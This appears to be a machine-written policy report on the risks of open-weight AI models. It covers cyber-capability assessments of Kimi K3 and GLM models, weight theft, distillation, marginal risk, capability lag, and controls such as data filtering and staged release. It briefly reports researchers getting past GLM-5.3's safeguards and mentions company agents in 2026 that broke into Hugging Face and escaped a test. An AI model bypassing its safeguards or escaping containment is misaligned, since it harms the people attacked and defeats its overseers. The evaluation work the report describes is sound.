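The June order used nearly all the powers described above within three weeks. It also shows their danger. Acting on disputed evidence and an uncertain legal basis, officials used a confidential letter to cut off customers in every country. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to have its own AI. The order would not have affected anyone running an open-weight model on their own machines, which is an advantage or a drawback depending on whether the order was justified.

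### The assessment of Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published their findings on the model's hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Two tests measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, consists of 41 tasks based on real flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in an attack, from reaching the faulty code to the most serious result, being able to run any program on the victim's computer. In The Last Ones, a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100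 million tokens each.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place:

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June 2026) | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

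Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. Four commercially available closed models had already completed it, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access.

They also found that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, even though nobody had removed them. AISI had a similar experience with other recent open-weight models, whose occasional refusals hardly slowed its testers.

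The assessment has considerable limits. The institutes called it preliminary and could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Like AISI's other simulated networks, this one had no defenders. It also had a route deliberately built through it and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes switched off the filters around the American models to measure their full ability, so the public would have got less help from those models than the scores suggest.

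Even a low success rate can be useful to an attacker who may try as often as they like. If the true rate is 10 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 22 attempts is:

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent

Each attempt to misuse a model on a closed service gives the developer another chance to notice and ban the user. The developer loses that chance when the model runs on private hardware, although a real victim might notice the failed attempts.

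Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment. While only Moonshot ran the model, it could have added filters or delayed publication, and the Chinese government could presumably have ordered it to. The American and British governments had no comparable authority over a company in Beijing. Once other people had downloaded the weights, no government could undo the release.

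Kimi K3 was not necessarily the more dangerous model. It was far weaker at hacking than the leading American models, so a small gap in a stronger model's safeguards might matter more than Kimi K3's lack of effective ones. But officials had fewer ways to respond to Kimi K3. In June, they could stop all access to a model and obtain a repair on the basis of a disputed finding about one bypass. When there was clear evidence in July that Kimi K3 would assist with attacks, officials could publish a report but could not stop access to the model or have it repaired.

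### Stolen and shared weights

A model whose weights have been stolen is harder to classify. The developer can still filter, repair or withdraw its own service, but it has no control over the thief's copy. Even so, the theft may not make the model widely available. A government that stole a rival's best model would have good reason to keep the copy secret and let only its own staff use it. The public's access to the model would not change, and an overseer might not know that there was a second operator.

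If a thief posts a model's weights online, the result is close to ordinary publication. The model might have fewer users than one published with a licence, because reputable hosts would probably refuse to offer it and companies would avoid it for legal reasons. Criminals would have less reason to avoid it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft. This is only moderately reassuring, because a careful thief copies the weights and leaves the original file in place, so the victim may never notice.

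Suppose instead that a developer gives the weights to a hundred partners under contract. It knows who they are and can demand security measures, inspect the partners and sue them. But it now depends on all of them. If each partner had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and at 0.1 per cent the result would be about 10 per cent. But such leaks do happen. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online. If partners instead use the model through a service, the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it, though some harm may already have been done, whereas one careless partner with the weights can make the model permanently public.

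### Partial copies

Distillation makes some of a closed model's abilities available without a leak of its weights. The original developer keeps its control over the original model but has none over the distilled one. If the distilled model's developer publishes its weights, anyone can download a model with those abilities.

People disagree about how often this happens. Anthropic has repeatedly said that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models by querying them systematically. In July 2026 the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's best outputs. Tech Policy Press reported that some American officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation.

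According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's test results support the accusation. The model did well on general benchmarks but poorly on advanced hacking. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company that trained a model on Claude's answers would have collected few examples of that skill. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and Chinese models had trailed American ones on such tests since early 2025. The dates also weaken the specific claim about Fable. Anthropic launched it on 9 June and switched it off from 12 June to 1 July, so by 16 July the public had been able to use it for less than three weeks. That might have been enough, since researchers have distilled some abilities from as few as 1,000 examples, but the short period makes a large role for Fable less likely than a role for Claude models in general.

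If The Decoder's explanation is right, filters on a closed model both prevent misuse and keep the most dangerous abilities out of models distilled from it, because nobody can train a model on answers the original never gives. A distilled model would then be a poor guide to how far a specific dangerous ability had spread, even if it matched the original on ordinary tests.

### A model too large for most people

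Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1. Its file takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which works out at little more than half a byte per parameter. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights requires:

(1.56 × 10¹²) ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 19.5 chips

In practice, running the model takes at least three servers with eight chips each, since it also needs memory for the text it is working on. Very few people own such equipment, so publishing the model might seem to have hardly made it available.

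But people don't have to own the hardware to use Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware noted that almost anyone with a modern rack of AI chips could run the model and charge others for using it. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights may have increased supply, since other companies could add capacity once they had them.

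A very large model is somewhat easier to oversee, because most of its users will go through a hosting company and there are far fewer hosts than users. Moonshot's licence also gives the developer a little influence over the larger hosts. This advantage is limited, because renting 24 chips is ordinary, and it is likely to shrink as chips improve and people make smaller versions of the model. From the day Kimi K3 was published, states and criminal groups with some money could run their own copy, while a person with a laptop would have to use someone else's.

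### Why nobody can verify deletion

If a government decided that a published model was too dangerous, it could order everyone to delete it, but it could not verify that they had. Although someone can prove that they have a file by answering questions about its contents, no such test can prove that they don't. A person who deletes one copy in front of an inspector may have another on a drive in a drawer. A drive large enough for Kimi K3 costs little and uses no power when unplugged.

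The government would have no list of who holds the weights. Download counts would not show even how many people hold them, because one person may download a file many times, or download it once and pass on a hundred copies. Searching computers for the file would work only against people who had not tried to hide it, because an owner could change the file's digital fingerprint by compressing or encrypting it, or by fine-tuning the model for a few minutes.

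Deleting almost every copy of a model's published weights would not be enough to withdraw the model. If 100,000 copies existed and their owners deleted 99.9 per cent of them, 100 would remain, and the owner of any one could put the model back online. Inspectors who account for nuclear material have an easier task, because nuclear material cannot be copied.

A takedown can still reduce casual use, because most people won't search for long and large sites and hosts usually obey the law. But the people the ban was meant to stop are likely to be among those who make an effort to keep the model.

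## Whether open release increases risk

A published model that nobody can recall is dangerous only if someone can use it to do serious harm that they could not have done anyway. The argument against publishing the weights of certain models therefore needs several premises:

1. Some models can help people cause serious harm.
2. Publishing a model's weights is permanent and removes most safeguards.
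3. The published model gives people more help than they could already get.
4. Defences will not be ready in time.
5. The harm outweighs the benefits of openness.

If the premises about capability, permanence, added help and defences are all true, publishing a model's weights increases risk. Whether a developer should keep the weights private also depends on how the harm compares with the benefits. Nearly every country allows cars, for example, even though they increase the risk of injury.

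The argument applies to few models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes precautions only for open-weight models whose dangerous abilities approach or match those of frontier models. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, developed the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, so it shows how much of the argument a leading open-weight developer accepts.

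### Whether models can help cause serious harm

The best evidence is about hacking, because an evaluator can give a model a computer to attack and see whether the model breaks in. In July 2026, AISI compared open and closed models on two kinds of test.

The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as reverse engineering or cryptography. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The second test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. The same limits on attempts and tokens applied.

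AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro:

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with similar results on the narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Closed model with similar results on the 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
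| Cost of one full attempt at the 32-step attack | $46 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85) |
| Cost of a narrow task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

The best open-weight model therefore trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also much cheaper. One attempt with Opus cost as much as 71 with V4-Pro, although more attempts help little if a model always gets stuck at the same step.

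AISI treats the 32-step result as weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model gets stuck because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. The lag may be slightly shorter than measured, since AISI did not tune the open models for best performance. AISI based the costs on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open models through other hosts. The study covers only hacking, so it does not measure how far open models trail in biology or persuasion.

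The simulated networks had no defenders and were built to be broken into, but an open-weight model has since succeeded against real software that hundreds of millions of people use. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on the Firefox browser. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can read a security repair before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such repairs to the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Epoch AI ran the test under controlled conditions, so it does not show that an attacker would have got past a company's other defences.

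Evidence about biological weapons is less direct. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks and refused none of the dangerous ones. However, answering questions about biology is much easier than making something work in a laboratory.

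### Whether publication removes safeguards for good

Hardly anyone disputes that open release is permanent. Tse and colleagues accept this and conclude that an ability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a closed one. Most people could not remove the safeguards from a very large model themselves, but they could download a copy that a professional team had altered.

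The usual objection is that closed models are not safe either. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Closed models have also caused serious incidents without criminals being involved. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and other organisations in the summer of 2026 were running inside the companies that made them.

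These cases show that closed models need better oversight, but they don't show that open release is harmless. OpenAI can repair its fine-tuning service or refuse a customer. Keeping weights private does not stop a company's own agents from escaping a test. Tse and colleagues leave the risk of losing control of a model out of their framework because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The premise is about misuse by outsiders, and open and closed models can differ greatly in their safeguards against that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI, a government body, had found a similar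 weakness in the previous model. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed the model to help develop attacks.

Tse and colleagues describe the release of GLM-5.3 as cautious. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The staged release gave defenders some extra time, but Z.ai still gave up control of the model when it published the weights.

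### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. If a model only repeats what is on Wikipedia, publishing it adds almost none. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
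2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily new defences could counter the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but anyone could now fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person and share the model with people who had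 no skill. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, and their use had already harmed real people.

President Biden's 2023 order asked the Commerce Department to report on open-weight models. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict them for now, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. In the same month Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), a group from AI companies, universities and civil society, agreed in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* that marginal risks and benefits should guide release decisions. They knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had published a model it clearly shouldn't have, although they called this judgement tentative.

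Those conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024, but the one about hacking now looks weak. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. An attack on Firefox that cost $1,000 casts doubt on both assumptions. Skilled attackers could already work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, but doing so now takes less skill and money.

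Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies how terrorists use technology, tested 27 models in July 2026 for a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. About a third of the nearly 2,500 answers to harmful requests gave meaningful help beyond what a web search would return. Whether a model was open did not predict the results well. The safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight. But two models that third parties had stripped of their safeguards complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. An open-weight model's good score is therefore little guide to how altered copies of it will behave.

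The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organisation had identified, and it included only four closed models. Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user might have got more help, but help given in a test may not lead to a real attack. The organisation has also recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical assistance, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases are serious evidence of misuse, but the total does not separate open models from closed ones, so it cannot show how much open release added to the harm.

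*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly gave 77 of its 153 participants, all of whom had little laboratory experience, access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the group without it.

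So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was still ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

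The trial used closed models, but with their safety classifiers turned off, much as they would be for someone running an open-weight model. Open models lag closed ones by around four months, so open models of similar general ability were probably available by the end of 2025. The trial is therefore good evidence that the open models of that time gave beginners only modest help with laboratory work. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training. It also did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials and equipment, where its effect might be larger or smaller.

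### The shifting baseline

A developer usually compares a new model with the models that people already have. Each release can then look harmless while the total risk grows. Suppose every developer accepts a release that makes some harm no more than 10 per cent likelier than before. After ten such releases, the harm would be up to:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely

Tse and colleagues warn about this effect and recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. Another solution is to keep an old baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, alongside the recent one. The recent baseline shows what one company's decision adds, while the old one shows how much the whole industry has changed what people can do.

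*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, a score of 323 on a general index, and gives the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 337. Kimi's weights had been public for almost four weeks when Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December. Criminals could already get a more capable model for free, so Ergo's release probably added little risk, unless it has some dangerous skill that is not reflected in its general score. But if Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had justified its own release by pointing to the models that rivals were about to publish, each company could have used the other's model as an excuse.

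### How far behind open models are

For hacking, defenders have roughly as much time to prepare as an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. Estimates of this lag vary considerably. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in October, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157, released in March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). It was therefore six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Epoch AI cautions that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

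Raschka measured the lag in general ability by matching each open-weight model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. This lag is about half of Barry's figure.

| Estimate | Ability | Best open-weight model tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
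| AISI, July 2026 | 32-step network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

Part of the difference comes from what the tests measure. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for general ability is shorter than its figure for hacking, which suggests that open models were further behind on hacking. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, so open models are not always further behind on hacking.

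The estimates also count time differently. AISI compares release dates, while Raschka and Barry count up to the day of the estimate, so their figures grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time between that release and the estimate. Barry's estimate also predates that release.

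The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. A possible reason is that public test questions end up in training data, which makes a model look better than it is. All these figures measure the distance to closed models that outsiders can test. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

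A sensible planning range for an overseer is therefore three to seven months. The date that matters is when the first sufficiently capable model appears, so planning for the average would be a mistake.

### Preparation time

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and repair weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. In July AISI was unsure whether open models would repeat the jump in ability that Mythos Preview represented. They did so in September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when GLM-5.3 also showed a strong ability to build complete attacks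 by itself.

Five months may or may not be enough. If L is the lag, the time a defender has to spare is:

L − (time to find the flaws + time to write the repairs + time to install them)

A hospital network might need 30 days for the first, 30 for the second and 90 for the third, or 150 days in all. It would finish a month late if the lag were four months (about 120 days), but two months early if the lag were seven months (about 210 days). The hospital's times are invented, but they show that the same network could finish late or on time depending on where the lag falls within AISI's range of four to seven months.

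Patches also create a new danger, because they can show attackers where to look. The Firefox test worked because each patch revealed where the flaw was, so a defender who writes patches quickly but delivers them slowly may be helping the attacker. Once a capable open-weight model is public, attackers can try to use it to exploit each newly patched flaw before users receive the patch. Software companies can greatly reduce this danger by delivering patches sooner after writing them.

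Open-weight models also help defenders, including organisations that can't send their code to an outside company or that the leading developers would never choose as trusted partners. Tse and colleagues think openness could strengthen a society's defences, but only if defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Defenders also have one lasting advantage in that they can examine their own systems from the inside.

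Preparation time helps less against harms that have no equivalent of a software patch. Someone can't install an update to stop classmates from making a fake sexual image of them, and Kapoor and colleagues thought plausible defences against such images were hard to find. They thought that stopping the spread of image models was generally not feasible, but that authorities could act against models tailored to make such images and against people who share the results. Defences against biological attacks include checks by companies that sell DNA, which can take years to put in place. A lag of a few months gives a government some warning, but not enough time to build such a defence from scratch.

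### The benefits of openness

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not have to send their data to anyone. This matters to hospitals, banks and law firms, which may have a legal duty to protect their data. Users also get a model that nobody else can alter or withdraw. During the 19 days when Claude Fable 5 was switched off, for example, a business with its own copy of an open model could carry on working.

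Independent safety research also depends on openness, because some of it requires researchers to look inside a model. Without open models, outside researchers would need a company's permission to study its AI. AISI's Model Transparency team uses open weights for some of its work. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire old models, after which nobody can repeat the experiments done on them. Open weights are not always enough, since a researcher tracing the source of a bias also needs the training data.

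Open models also put pressure on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a general index, at 60 per cent of the price. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, campaigns for open technology, but it gives examples of uses that a large company might never have developed. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. However, Kapoor and colleagues doubted that open models would do much to reduce concentration in chipmaking and cloud computing.

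People living under authoritarian governments may need privacy to stay physically safe. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy), Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, describes a dissident planning a protest. If she uses a closed model, the company can read her questions, and a government can demand them or a spy can steal them. She may also be unable to pay for it, because closed models usually require a credit card from an accepted bank. The foundation has helped dozens of activists use AI, and some have built tools for the families of political prisoners or for communicating when the internet is down.

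Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the assistants that activists need, but this may change quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match frontier models within a year. This trend would increase the risk as well as the benefit, because a dangerous ability would reach home computers about a year after it first appeared.

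Many of these benefits do not depend on publishing the most capable models. A farmer's phone can't run Kimi K3, and a speech model for te reo Māori does not need the ability to attack a browser. These uses would continue if developers withheld only the few most dangerous models. The proper comparison is therefore between a particular release's marginal risk and its marginal benefit, as Bateman and colleagues recommended. Withholding those models would still reduce some benefits. Price competition and research into the dangers of frontier models both require open models close to the frontier. A dissident with a good computer would also have to use an older assistant than the one available to the government she opposes.

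### The open-weight paradox

Gomes argues that restricting open models could make the world less safe, which he calls the open-weight paradox. If governments restrict these models without offering a supervised alternative, he expects people to turn to informal channels, depend more on foreign cloud companies, and move to suppliers outside Western rules. Overseers would then be able to see much less of the activity.

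Restriction could also concentrate power. Gomes cites a survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the chips that AI needs. China and the United States together had nearly as many such regions as the rest of the world. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so without open weights they would have to rent AI from a few foreign companies and accept those companies' decisions about what it may say. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, whereas people who download a model can set their own limits.

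The evidence that restriction drives people into hiding is too indirect to fully support the argument. Gomes points to the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that their employees were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules about AI, but not what happens when a developer withholds a model's weights, because nobody can smuggle or secretly use a file that never left the company. The paradox is convincing for models that are already public, where a ban would mainly affect people who obey the law, but much less so for an unpublished model, unless a comparable one is available elsewhere.

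An equivalent model is often already available elsewhere. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban on open models would leave users with Chinese ones, most of which are less safe in his view. Businesses choose open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, so they would not necessarily go back to closed ones. He adds that the United States could hardly negotiate safety standards for open models with China if it had none of its own. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but it would be much weaker if China restricted its most dangerous models too. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 suggests that at least one Chinese developer sees a reason for caution. The argument also doesn't show that American developers should publish a model well ahead of any that China has made public, since that model would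 have no equivalent elsewhere.

### Which premises carry the disagreement

Few people dispute that publishing a model is permanent, and Z.ai accepts this as readily as its critics do. There is no longer much doubt that some models can help people cause serious harm through hacking, and it has been clear for years that some can do so through fake sexual images. Informed people still disagree about biology, where models score well on tests but have not yet helped beginners succeed much in the laboratory.

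Most of the disagreement is about marginal risk, and about how to weigh it against the benefits. Small differences in the estimates can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that the yearly chance of a biological attack is 0.1 per cent, that an attack would cost $1 trillion, and that a new open-weight model multiplies the chance by r. The expected extra cost per year is:

0.001 × (r − 1) × $1 trillion

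The expected added cost is $420 million a year if r = 1.42, the central estimate from the laboratory trial, and $1.6 billion if r = 2.62, the top of the interval. Someone who valued the benefits of the release at $1 billion a year would publish the model at the lower figure and withhold it at the higher one. The chance and the cost used here are invented, and success at laboratory tasks is not the same as an attack. Still, two people could reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same trial.

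People disagree about the premise about defences for a different reason, which is that its truth depends partly on what governments and companies do. It is less true for browsers if the browser maker delivers fixes within a day, but it remains true for hospitals that take three months to install them.

People who agree on all of these estimates may still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. A developer that delays publication can still publish later, which favours waiting when the evidence is thin. But delay deprives people of a model they would have used, and it achieves little if a rival publishes something similar a month later. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for a model with a clearly dangerous ability that no public model has, and weakest for one that only matches models people can already download.

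## Proposed controls on open-weight models

A developer can change, test, delay or withhold a model before publishing its weights. Once the weights are public, a government can act only on the people who host, sell or use the model. The proposals for controlling open-weight models therefore differ most in when they would take effect.

### Filtering the training data

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place, so people can easily recover it. A developer could instead remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training data so that the model never learns the subject.

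*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The filter used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a classifier to select which of them to remove. The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

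The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering was more than ten times as effective against this attack as defences added after training, and did not significantly reduce the models' general performance. Casper and colleagues add that the filter used less than 1 per cent of the compute needed for training but also removed many harmless documents.

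The attack was long by the standards of such experiments but cheap in absolute terms. Using the formula for training compute, it took:

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

One H100 running at the speed of Meta's chips could do this in about nine hours. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can defeat a casual attacker, but not that it would defeat a group with a few dozen chips and a good collection of scientific papers. Such a group might not need to fine-tune the model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool, because filtering had removed their knowledge of it but not their ability to reason about what they read.

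Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It works less well for narrow topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Nobody can yet predict which abilities a model will develop from a given set of documents, so a dangerous ability might still emerge from text that passes every filter.

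Hacking is a hard case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement:

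(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 per cent

The effect was larger than it sounds, since the model's shortfall from a perfect score doubled, from 9.5 to 19 points. But an attacker who can try many times would barely notice the difference, and the scores do not measure how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing skill. The most likely explanation for the small effect is that much of hacking is ordinary programming, which no developer would remove from a model it hopes to sell to programmers.

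Filtering out information about pathogens also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as people developing vaccines. A developer could address this by keeping an unfiltered version private and offering it to vetted scientists as a service.

### Problems that researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models and sort them into five groups. The UK AI Security Institute's review covers similar methods and judges how well some of them work:

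| Group | Aim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep the model from learning dangerous skills | Results differ between subjects, and filters make mistakes at large scale |
| Tamper-resistant training and "unlearning" | Make safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning | Dozens of examples can undo current methods within minutes |
| Tampering tests | Measure what the model could do after hostile changes | Testers need the weights and must anticipate what attackers will try |
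| Staged release | Learn how people use the model before publishing it | The developer loses sight of most use once the weights are public |
| Tracing | Identify a model and its descendants after release | A determined person can remove the identifying marks |

The last group of controls could help investigators but would not prevent misuse. For example, a hidden pattern in the weights might show that a fraudster's model was derived from a particular release. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting model-sharing sites to adopt such tools.

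### Tests by people with the weights

Asking an open-weight model dangerous questions reveals little about how it will behave after people modify it. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends full-access audits, in which testers receive the weights before release, fine-tune the model for harmful use, and measure how harmful it can become. The institute considers these audits and training data filtering two of the most important methods available.

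A good audit would have to imitate a realistic attacker. Testers who spend a day on fine-tuning may miss what a criminal group could achieve in three months, and better techniques will appear after the release. The developer can leave a margin of safety by declining to publish a model that comes close to a dangerous level of capability.

An audit also matters only if someone acts on the result. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published its most advanced open models of early 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework. Without a common standard, one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes an equivalent.

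### Release in stages

In a staged release like that of GLM-5.3, the developer widens access step by step and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming has happened. Before publishing them, it can watch how people use the model and change its plans.

The rarity of serious misuse limits how much a developer can learn this way. If a developer checks n conversations and finds no serious misuse, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. After a million conversations, the rate could still be as high as three per million, which would mean up to 3,000 cases in a billion conversations with the published model. The real number might be higher, since criminals have reason to wait for a version that nobody monitors.

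A trial period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe. Staged release is more useful for finding unexpected abilities and giving defenders a head start. A developer can also use staged release to learn that a model is too dangerous to publish, unless the developer has already promised to release the weights by a fixed date, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

### Tiers of openness

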